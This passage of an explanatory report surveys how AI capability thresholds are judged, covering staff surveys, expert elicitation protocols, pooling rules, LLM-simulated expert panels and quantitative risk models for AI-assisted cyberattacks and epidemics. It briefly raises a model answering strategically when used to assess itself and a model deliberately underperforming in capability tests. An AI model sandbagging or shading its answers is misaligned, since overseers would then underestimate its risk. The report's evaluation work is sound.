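With half the work in coding, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output. The formula assumes AI doesn't help with the other half. If AI made that half 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to about 3.2.

The main difficulty is that eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote very roughly 1.83 times as much code for similar tasks when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by this factor would reduce it to about 4.4-fold. Kwa also mentions code of little value that nobody would have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. The table shows the formula's results under different assumptions, including, in the last row, that half of the remaining code is useless.

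| Growth in useful code | Coding was 30% of the work | 50% | 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-fold | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4-fold | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.2-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, well above the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The same code record can therefore support Kwa's estimate, Redwood Research's guess and even the fourfold gain in the staff poll. Kwa has a good argument against the lowest figures. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code, so more verbose code probably explains little of that jump.

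Records from other companies give more reason for caution. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Anthropic has found that human review is becoming a bottleneck in its own work, although it reports that staff correct Claude less often than they used to.

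Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI and how much of the merged code people still use months later. The result would still be an estimate of research output, not of the pace of progress.

### Designing a survey that could change the determination

Redwood Research wants companies to keep surveying their staff, because careful answers are among the best evidence about models the public can't use. It was unhappy with the fourfold figure mainly because Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how long people had spent on it. A company could fix most of the problems described here at little cost:

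1. Write down beforehand which results would change the determination. Anthropic set no such line for Opus 4.6. It said only that it would expect many staff across most areas to answer yes if a model had crossed the threshold.
2. Define one quantity precisely. For productivity, METR suggests asking how long people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For replacing a researcher, the question should spell out what the job includes and how much work on tools it assumes.
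3. Ask for a percentage, under a neutral title, and don't mention what the company expects, since a suggested answer tends to pull replies towards it.
4. Survey two groups and report them separately. A random sample of staff shows how experience varies between teams. A smaller group should understand the definitions well. METR recommends managers and people who study productivity, while Redwood Research prefers employees who have thought hard about the question, even if they aren't typical.
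5. Follow up with everyone, or with people chosen at random from across the range of answers. Someone with no stake in the release should do this. Publish the original answers next to the revised ones, and count a missing answer as missing.
6. Check a random selection of answers against the work itself. If possible, time some tasks with and without AI to see how far staff misjudge the difference.
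7. Ask the same people the same questions about the next model.

The line in step 1 has to include a rule for combining the answers, because a company that picks the rule after seeing the answers is in effect picking the determination. Suppose Anthropic had asked for percentages about Opus 4.6, and the eleven sceptics had said 5%, the three people who thought replacement was likely 60%, and the two who thought it was already possible 90%. The median would be 5% and the mean about 26%. A company that acts at 20% would start its safeguards if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

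## Collecting expert judgment in a structured way

A good rule for combining answers can't make up for poor answers, and people who estimate without preparation make predictable mistakes. *Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists, along with how uncertain they are. Nuclear regulators and climate scientists use it for quantities that nobody can measure directly. Researchers now use it for AI, for example to estimate how likely an attacker with a given AI model is to write working malware.

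### What unstructured judgment gets wrong

*Anchoring* is the pull of an initial number or framing on a later estimate. In the original experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

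Later research supports anchoring in general better than it supports the wheel experiment. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 6,344 people in 36 samples on four questions from a 1995 study, such as the height of Mount Everest. Each question came with a number that was clearly too high or too low. According to *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, the effect was stronger than in the 1995 study, but *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out that the gap between the groups' average answers had shrunk. Researchers usually measure the effect by dividing this gap by the spread of the answers, so the effect can grow even when the gap shrinks if people's answers vary less.

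*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that answers given after high and low anchors differ by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, so the average person who sees a high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80% of those who see a low one. The effect remains large after a correction for unpublished results, but it is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number, as in the wheel experiment. It also varies by field. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies of legal decisions that had a control group. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

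Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence for this explanation. If it is wrong, telling experts to adjust further may not help much, and it is safer to hide other people's numbers from them until they have answered. Giving experts enough time should also help, since *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found stronger anchoring in people who had to keep other things in mind.

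When experts judge dangerous capabilities, the anchor is usually a number such as last year's forecast or the company's draft estimate. These numbers carry information, so experts can reasonably move towards them to some extent. But an organisation may then count the same information several times. For example, if five experts all lean towards a published figure of 5%, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the figure itself.

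People also give ranges that are too narrow. If they are 98% sure of each range, the truth should fall outside about 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the truth fell outside about 30% of the time. People with more expertise were overconfident too.

The form of the question can turn overconfidence into excessive caution. In one experiment, people gave values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of falling beyond, but the truth fell beyond them 24% of the time. A second group saw those values and estimated the chances directly. This group was too cautious, giving an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. A facilitator who wants the probability that a model exceeds a threshold should therefore ask for it directly, also ask for a range of possible capability levels, and discuss any conflict between the answers.

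When experts defer to one another, the group looks more certain than its evidence justifies. If four members of a five-person panel change their answers to match the chair's, the report will show five people in agreement even though the panel has only one independent opinion. Averaging their answers won't improve accuracy, because averaging helps only when people make different errors.

### Delphi and IDEA

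The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, is meant to reduce deference by keeping the experts apart. They all read the same briefing, and each sends the facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, so the experts don't know which estimate came from the most senior person. They then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

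Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. At the current pace, AI time horizons would roughly double in that time.

Delphi also introduces its own anchor, because everyone sees the panel's average. A short break between rounds doesn't solve this, since *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports that anchors still affected people's answers 10 to 14 days later. Experts whose answers converge may have been convinced by the arguments or may just have drifted towards the middle, so the facilitator should ask everyone who changes an answer which argument changed it.

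In Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Delphi panels were more accurate than the average answer of people working alone in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of these studies tested students on general knowledge, so they are only moderate evidence about specialists.

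IDEA does more about overconfidence. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how sure they are that the range contains the truth.
2. Discuss. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts compare their evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
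3. Estimate. Each expert privately answers again.
4. Aggregate. The facilitator pools the second answers, usually by averaging them. The experts don't have to agree.

The first step makes experts think about the extremes before they settle on a best guess. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this format on epidemiologists and ecologists. When the experts' ranges were converted to a common 80% confidence level, they contained the true value 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies.

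Hemming and colleagues tested the full protocol remotely in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), with 76 people who predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones, and the discussion improved both. Because the protocol has only two rounds and requires no travel, a company could probably run it in a few weeks.

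### SHELF and Cooke's classical model

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) produces one probability distribution that the group accepts. The experts first review a shared file of evidence and privately write down their own ranges, which counters overconfidence and the influence of whoever speaks first. The facilitator plots each expert's answers as a curve and shows the curves together. The group then discusses the differences and agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so the experts can accept the result without giving up their own views.

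SHELF needs a trained facilitator and often a day or more of everyone's time for a handful of quantities. The result comes with well-documented reasons, but a confident speaker can dominate the final stage. SHELF also has the weakest validation record of the four protocols. Researchers have rarely scored its agreed distributions against outcomes, partly because organisations use it for quantities that take years to become known.

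Roger Cooke's classical model deals with experts who differ in skill. Alongside the real questions, experts answer *seed questions* from the same field, to which the facilitator knows the answers and the experts don't. For each, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst calculates

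2*N* × Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln(*s*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i* and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share that should have. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are three experts with 20 seed questions each:

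| True answers in each interval | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 8, 10, 1 | 2 of 20 | 0.97 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. If all three experts gave equally narrow ranges, the best-calibrated one would get about 90% of the weight and the next about 10%.

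Most of the extra work is writing good seed questions, which must be close to the real subject but hard to look up. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke used some of the seed questions from 33 studies to set the experts' weights and the rest to test those weights. The weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 studies, on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the experts' ranges. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, while the equally weighted panels were better calibrated. Equal weights therefore look safer for ruling out a dangerous capability, where the worse mistake is a range that leaves out the truth.

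IDEA seems the best choice for a company with a few weeks to decide. The company could add about ten seed questions to check the panel for overconfidence, even if it weights all the experts' answers equally.

### Turning five answers into one

*Pooling* means combining several estimates into one by a stated rule. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Their mean is 16.4% and their median is 5%. To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives 0.020, 0.053, 0.053, 0.111 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.099, which converts back to a probability of 9.0%.

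A company that acts at 10% would start its safeguards if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other rules. Each rule is defensible under different assumptions about why the experts disagree.

The mean makes sense if the experts hold rival views of the world and each view is equally likely to be right. If there is a one in five chance that only the expert who answered 60% understands the situation, the company should account for that chance when it calculates expected harm. But one careless or strategic answer can decide the outcome. Here, any answer above 28% from the fifth expert would put the mean above the threshold.

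The median protects against such answers, and against experts who misread the question. But it can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. If the expert at 10% also moved to 60%, the median would still be 5%, even though two of the five experts would think the model had probably crossed the threshold.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have largely the same evidence but read it differently. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled figure afterwards. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't, so that every expert should double their odds. The geometric mean gives 16.5% either way, while the mean gives 23.2% if the experts update first and 28.2% if the analyst updates afterwards. However, very low answers have a large effect on the geometric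 mean, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If the expert who said 2% had said 0.01%, it would fall from 9.0% to 3.3%, while the mean would barely change.

The company should choose the rule before it sees the answers. The facilitator should present the outlier's reasons, and the experts should discuss them, before anyone calculates a pooled figure. If the experts first see that most of the panel is near 5%, they may treat 60% as a mistake. The expert who gave that estimate may be the only one who has watched the model complete a dangerous task, or may have answered a different question. The last two rows of the table show what could happen after the discussion.

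| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion: 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 16.4% | 5% | 9.0% |
| The outlier had misread the question: 2%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 10% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.0% |
| The outlier persuades the others: 20%, 30%, 30%, 40%, 60% | 36% | 30% | 35.1% |

In both cases, the three rules now lead to the same decision. If the experts still disagree after a proper discussion, the company should report all five numbers alongside the pooled one.

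### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

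The panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments take no further measures. It was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both figures fell to about 12% in a scenario with cost-effective safety measures.

These figures are means, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the medians might be much lower. Anyone can check this in the public data. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, mostly reflects which experts took part, and it would shrink with a larger panel even if everyone made the same mistake. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who study a risk may be more worried about it than others. From the second round on, the survey form came pre-filled with participants' previous answers, which probably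 discouraged them from changing their minds.

The definition of catastrophe also covers both $100 billion of harm and a million deaths, which would be far worse. If cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, the baseline that Anterola and colleagues used, AI would need to add only 4% to those losses to cause $100 billion of harm in five years. Saeri and colleagues warn that the 18 risks probably overlap, and they didn't estimate a joint probability, so the risks shouldn't be combined as if they were independent. Doing so at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

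The study is more useful for comparing risks than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Participants judged how much harm AI might do over five years, which depends on defences, laws and attackers as well as on what any one model can do.

### Language models as panel members

Some researchers have replaced the human experts with language models, mainly to save time and money. Lorenz and Fritz gave one model five roles, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each simulated expert wrote an estimate with reasons, the model summarised the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts then revised their estimates. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old.

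Lorenz and Fritz first tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the simulated experts estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average success rate. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates became almost useless, so the simulated experts were relying heavily on what they knew about particular models.

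They then repeated a study in which two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malware with help from AI models of increasing ability. The panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the panel with the higher estimates by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points, mostly because Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates.

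The simulated panels did worse on open-ended numbers and distant dates. In a study of ransomware, their estimates agreed well with people's on probabilities but less well on the number of attackers and the frequency of attacks. In a repeat of an expert study on melting ice sheets, both models estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 mm to sea level by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

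Whether simulated experts estimate risk higher or lower than human experts seems to depend on the model simulating them. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found that simulated experts' probability estimates came within 6% of human estimates on average. They warned that simulated experts might underestimate risk, because in earlier tests the simulated answers had resembled those of the more cautious human experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also reports a close match with only one of two human groups. In the malware study, however, Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human panel, so a fixed correction to simulated estimates would not work.

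Simulated experts also agree too closely when the same model plays all of them. On the ransomware questions, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. Five roles played by one model therefore provide little more evidence than one. In the benchmark tests, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A model that can solve harder tasks should add more risk, and Barrett and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, but the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell.

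Simulated panels seem useful for testing a question before human experts answer it. In the ransomware study, the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Human experts estimated the size of a payment, given that the victim pays. Most of the simulated experts started from the average over all attacks, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and reran it, which brought GPT-5.1's estimate within 6% of the human median. Making the same correction with a human panel would probably have required another round.

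Using simulated experts to decide whether a model is dangerous is harder to justify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that this is circular because the tool making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A model might also answer strategically if it has information about how its answer will be used. At a minimum, a company should not use a model as a simulated expert when assessing that model or its successor.

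### Experts on events that have never happened

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody is an expert on an unprecedented event. A virologist may know how hard it is to grow a virus but not how much an AI model would help a beginner do it. Participants in the workshop said people who know both subjects are very rare. They disagreed about whether good general forecasters could substitute for them.

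METR's first trial with programmers is a good reason to take this objection seriously. Economists and machine learning specialists both predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but the programmers took longer with it. No way of pooling or weighting the two groups' predictions would have produced a forecast of a slowdown.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that AI "resists prediction" and that governments rely too heavily on ranking its dangers by likelihood. They give the example of influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Britain's preparations did not account for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms can spread. They propose supplementing these rankings by collecting a wide range of scenarios and building government capabilities that would help in many of them.

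That is sensible advice for deciding what a government should be able to do, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The method also depends on expert judgment, because someone has to rate how well each capability would work in each scenario. In the pilot, the research team did this itself, for 13 of 65 capabilities. A company that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to add safeguards. Leaving them out makes sense only if crossing the threshold is unlikely enough, so the company is relying on an estimate even if it never states one.

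Breaking the question into parts that people know about should make it easier to answer. A virologist can judge which laboratory steps most beginners fail at, and someone who tests models can judge how well the model explains those steps. The panel still has to combine the answers, but its members can see which part they disagree about.

The objection to seed questions is harder to answer, because Colson and Cooke showed only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others in the same study, not that it predicts performance on a question about the first AI-assisted pandemic. It helps to use seed questions that resemble the real one and will be answered soon, such as what a running uplift trial will find or how a new model will score on a private test. Jackson and colleagues similarly propose checking parts of a risk estimate against controlled trials. If the whole panel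 gets the trial result badly wrong, the company should widen the panel's ranges or rely on other evidence.

Even well-chosen seed questions can't confirm very small probabilities. Suppose a panel gives a 1% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If the true chance of each were 10%, there would still be a 12% chance that none happened (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). That chance falls below 5% only with 29 or more events, and few panels answer that many seed questions, let alone that many about events they consider very unlikely.

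## Estimating the probability of harm from a capability score

A capability score shows what a model can do, but the harm also depends on how many people misuse the model, how often they try and how much damage each success does. Quantitative risk models multiply estimates of these factors, with the aim of turning a benchmark score into a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year". Experts supply most of the estimates, considering one part of an attack at a time.

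### From a scenario to a number

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for building these models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides the work into six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that an attempt must complete and the damage from a success.
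3. Estimate each of these without AI, from past incidents where possible.
4. Choose a relevant benchmark for each part, and pick about five of its tasks, in order of difficulty, as markers of capability.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model at each marker.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that carries their uncertainty through to the result.

The fifth step connects benchmark scores to harm. Experts assume that a model solves the marker task and every easier task more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They consider what else such a model could probably do, then estimate, for example, an attacker's chance of completing one step of an attack with its help. The analyst interpolates between the markers.

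This invented example has 20 attempts a year and three steps. The rate for each step applies only to attempts that completed the earlier steps.

| Hardest task the model solves | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attempt | Expected successes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Easy | 50% | 50% | 24% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9% | 1.8 |
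| Hard | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% | 2.4 |

With the strongest model, expected successes rise from 1.0 to 2.4. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 64% to 92%.

The table also shows that defences would help at step 2. AI doesn't affect that step, so even a model that made the other steps certain could not raise the overall success rate above 50%. If defenders halved the success rate at step 2, expected successes with the strongest model would fall from 2.4 to 1.2.

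The example assumes that every attacker can use the model. Anterola and colleagues adjust for differences in access by multiplying AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. If only 5 of the 20 attempts in the example had the strongest model's help, expected successes would be 15 × 5% + 5 × 12% = 1.35.

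### How wide the result becomes

Nobody knows these inputs exactly. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that there will be between 10 and 40 attempts, and 90% sure that the success rate with AI will be between 4% and 36%. The central estimates are still 20 and 12%. Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The table gives the results, assuming errors are symmetrical in ratio terms, so that half the central estimate is as likely as double.

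| What is uncertain | 90% range for successes a year |
| --- | --- |
| Only the number of attempts | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Only the success rate | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| Both, independently | 0.65 to 8.8 |
| Both, always high or low together | 0.4 to 14.4 |

When both inputs are uncertain and independent, the top of the range is more than 13 times the bottom. The range includes results below 1.0, which is the expected number without AI.

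The average of the simulated results is about 3.3, higher than the central estimate of 2.4, because the high results are much further from the centre than the low ones. A company that wants to know the expected harm should use the average, because multiplying everyone's best guesses will give too low a figure.

A company can also use the table to decide what to study next. A trial that settled the success rate would leave a fourfold range in the estimate of harm, while knowing the number of attempts exactly would leave a ninefold range. The number of attempts matters even less for measuring how much AI adds to the risk. If AI changes only the success rate, the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is 12% / 5% = 2.4, however many attempts there are.

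For each run, SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's inputs. An expert who is pessimistic about every step therefore produces some very high totals, which would mostly disappear if the analyst averaged the experts' answers for each step.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. A single scenario had ten inputs with five markers each, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The experts therefore worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers used experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human expert checked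 the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated yearly damage was higher with the best models of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing. Estimated damage was much higher still for a model that could solve all the tasks in the two benchmarks. Today's models are probably closer to that model than to the best ones of October 2025.

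In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. One reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall was an artefact, because the estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges and the simulated experts often gave much narrower ones for attacks with AI. Narrowing a lopsided range cuts off the highest values, which lowers the average. In the invented example, removing the ranges would reduce the average from 3.3 to 2.4 even if nobody changed their best guess. Analysts comparing two risk estimates should first check that the ranges come from the same procedure.

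In some cases the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The uncertainty was also spread fairly evenly across the inputs, so a better estimate of any one of them would not have reduced the total uncertainty much.

The ransomware scenario shows how large the uncertainty was. Without AI, the researchers estimated 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success, or $102 million a year. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. A company could not use this result to tell whether the scenario exceeds a limit of, say, $500 million.

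The human experts expected AI to add far more damage in this scenario than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as much. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If one group's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% lower than the other's, its total is about an eleventh (0.45³) of the other's.

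The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the marker tasks got harder. In their discussion, some argued that AI would speed up the technical work and so allow many more attacks. Others thought criminals were held back mainly by the risk of arrest and the need for a reputation, which a better coding model would not change. Some answers looked careless. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

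The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The models seem more useful for finding the steps where AI helps attackers most, but even those findings are tentative because they rely on simulated experts.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

There have been too few biological attacks to estimate the probability of each step from past cases, so researchers have asked forecasters about the outcome directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and under various safeguards.

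According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several specified capabilities. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and larger epidemics would add to that. Forecasts under different safeguards can show how much of this increase a policy would remove. For example, a safeguard that prevented three-quarters of it would lower the annual risk to 0.6%.

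One of the specified capabilities was matching a top-performing team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. AI may already have this capability, since leading models now far outperform expert virologists on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because people who imagine a model with a top virology score probably also imagine that AI has advanced in other ways, such as getting better at guiding a beginner's hands-on work. If the score arrives without those advances, the risk should be lower than they said. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet, which is some evidence of a gap between test scores and hands-on help.

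The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, predicted that trial's results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. This is a reason to include superforecasters on panels about biological risk, though predicting one trial is much easier than predicting an epidemic. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028. The estimates moved much closer together, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so their agreement is only partly new evidence.

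The forecasters also said that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. The risk could reasonably rise by less than the uplift if laboratory skill limits only some of the people who might cause an epidemic. For instance, if a quarter of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same, the total becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 times the old risk.

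### Reasons to distrust the numbers

Jackson and colleagues, in their 2026 report on open problems in risk modelling, warn that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Each step added to a model requires another estimate, and small changes in these estimates can change the conclusion. Nobody can check the final estimates against experience, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

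The inputs also depend on one another. A model that is better than expected at one step of an attack will probably be better at the others too, and easier attacks may attract more attackers. Most current risk models treat the inputs as independent, partly because the number of pairwise relationships grows so quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. In the invented example, making the two inputs rise and fall together increases the average from 3.3 successes a year to about 4.3, even though neither input's own range has changed.

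Weak capability elicitation creates a similar dependence. If testers fail to get a model's best performance, or the model deliberately underperforms, all estimates based on its scores will be too low together. SaferAI expects that this possibility would matter more than any other input if a risk model included it.

The scenarios also leave out much of the risk. SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, while its categories of attacker, target and attack allow 560 combinations. It favoured attacks that had been common in the past, so it could easily have missed new kinds that only AI makes possible. Its ranges also describe uncertainty about average damage, which can understate the contribution of a very rare but enormous attack.

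Finally, benchmark tasks often differ from the real-world tasks that matter. Whether a victim would pay the ransom was one of the inputs the human experts disagreed about most. The researchers had linked this input to a benchmark of cybersecurity puzzles, and many experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from the puzzles.

Real models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, although the marker questions were written as if they did. On one benchmark, the best model for which the researchers had results solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To place the model on the scale, the researchers added these ranks, which gave 113. They then added the ranks of all the tasks, starting with the easiest, and stopped at the 14th because including the next would have taken the total above 113 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). They therefore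 treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them, so the experts' answers described a model quite different from the real one.

### Why estimate anyway

The best reply to these objections is that a company that states no number still acts on one, as with capability thresholds. Suppose a company turns down a safeguard that would cost $20 million a year and halve the damage its model adds. If it is weighing costs against damage, it must believe the added damage is below $40 million a year. Colleagues and regulators can challenge that figure only if the company writes it down.

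People can also notice when a written numerical estimate is wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and crime statistics show nothing unusual, the modellers have to re-examine their assumptions. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This check is weaker in practice because AI and defences both keep changing, and it is hard to tell what caused a change in the statistics.

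This reply justifies making estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate enough for every purpose. Workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models, each suited to a different question. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by how much damage they would prevent, which may be all a company needs to choose between the safeguards. When models give different results, the modelers can look for the assumption responsible. Matching results are more convincing when the models use different experts and benchmarks, since otherwise they may share the same mistakes.

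Deciding whether total risk is below a fixed limit is much harder. Because the scenarios cover only part of the danger, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current totals as lower bounds. If nine scenarios already add up to more damage than a government will accept, including the missing scenarios can only strengthen the case for action, provided the nine estimates are not too high. If the nine add up to less than the limit, the company still has to show that the scenarios it left out would not push the total above it.

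## Combining several kinds of evidence into one estimate

A risk model multiplies estimates of different quantities, but evaluators often have conflicting kinds of evidence about a single quantity. For example, an index may suggest that a company's progress has doubled, while its staff say they work twelve times as fast and its public models look roughly in line with the old trend. Evaluators have to combine this evidence into one estimate without counting the same information twice.

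### A procedure for combining evidence

The work goes in this order:

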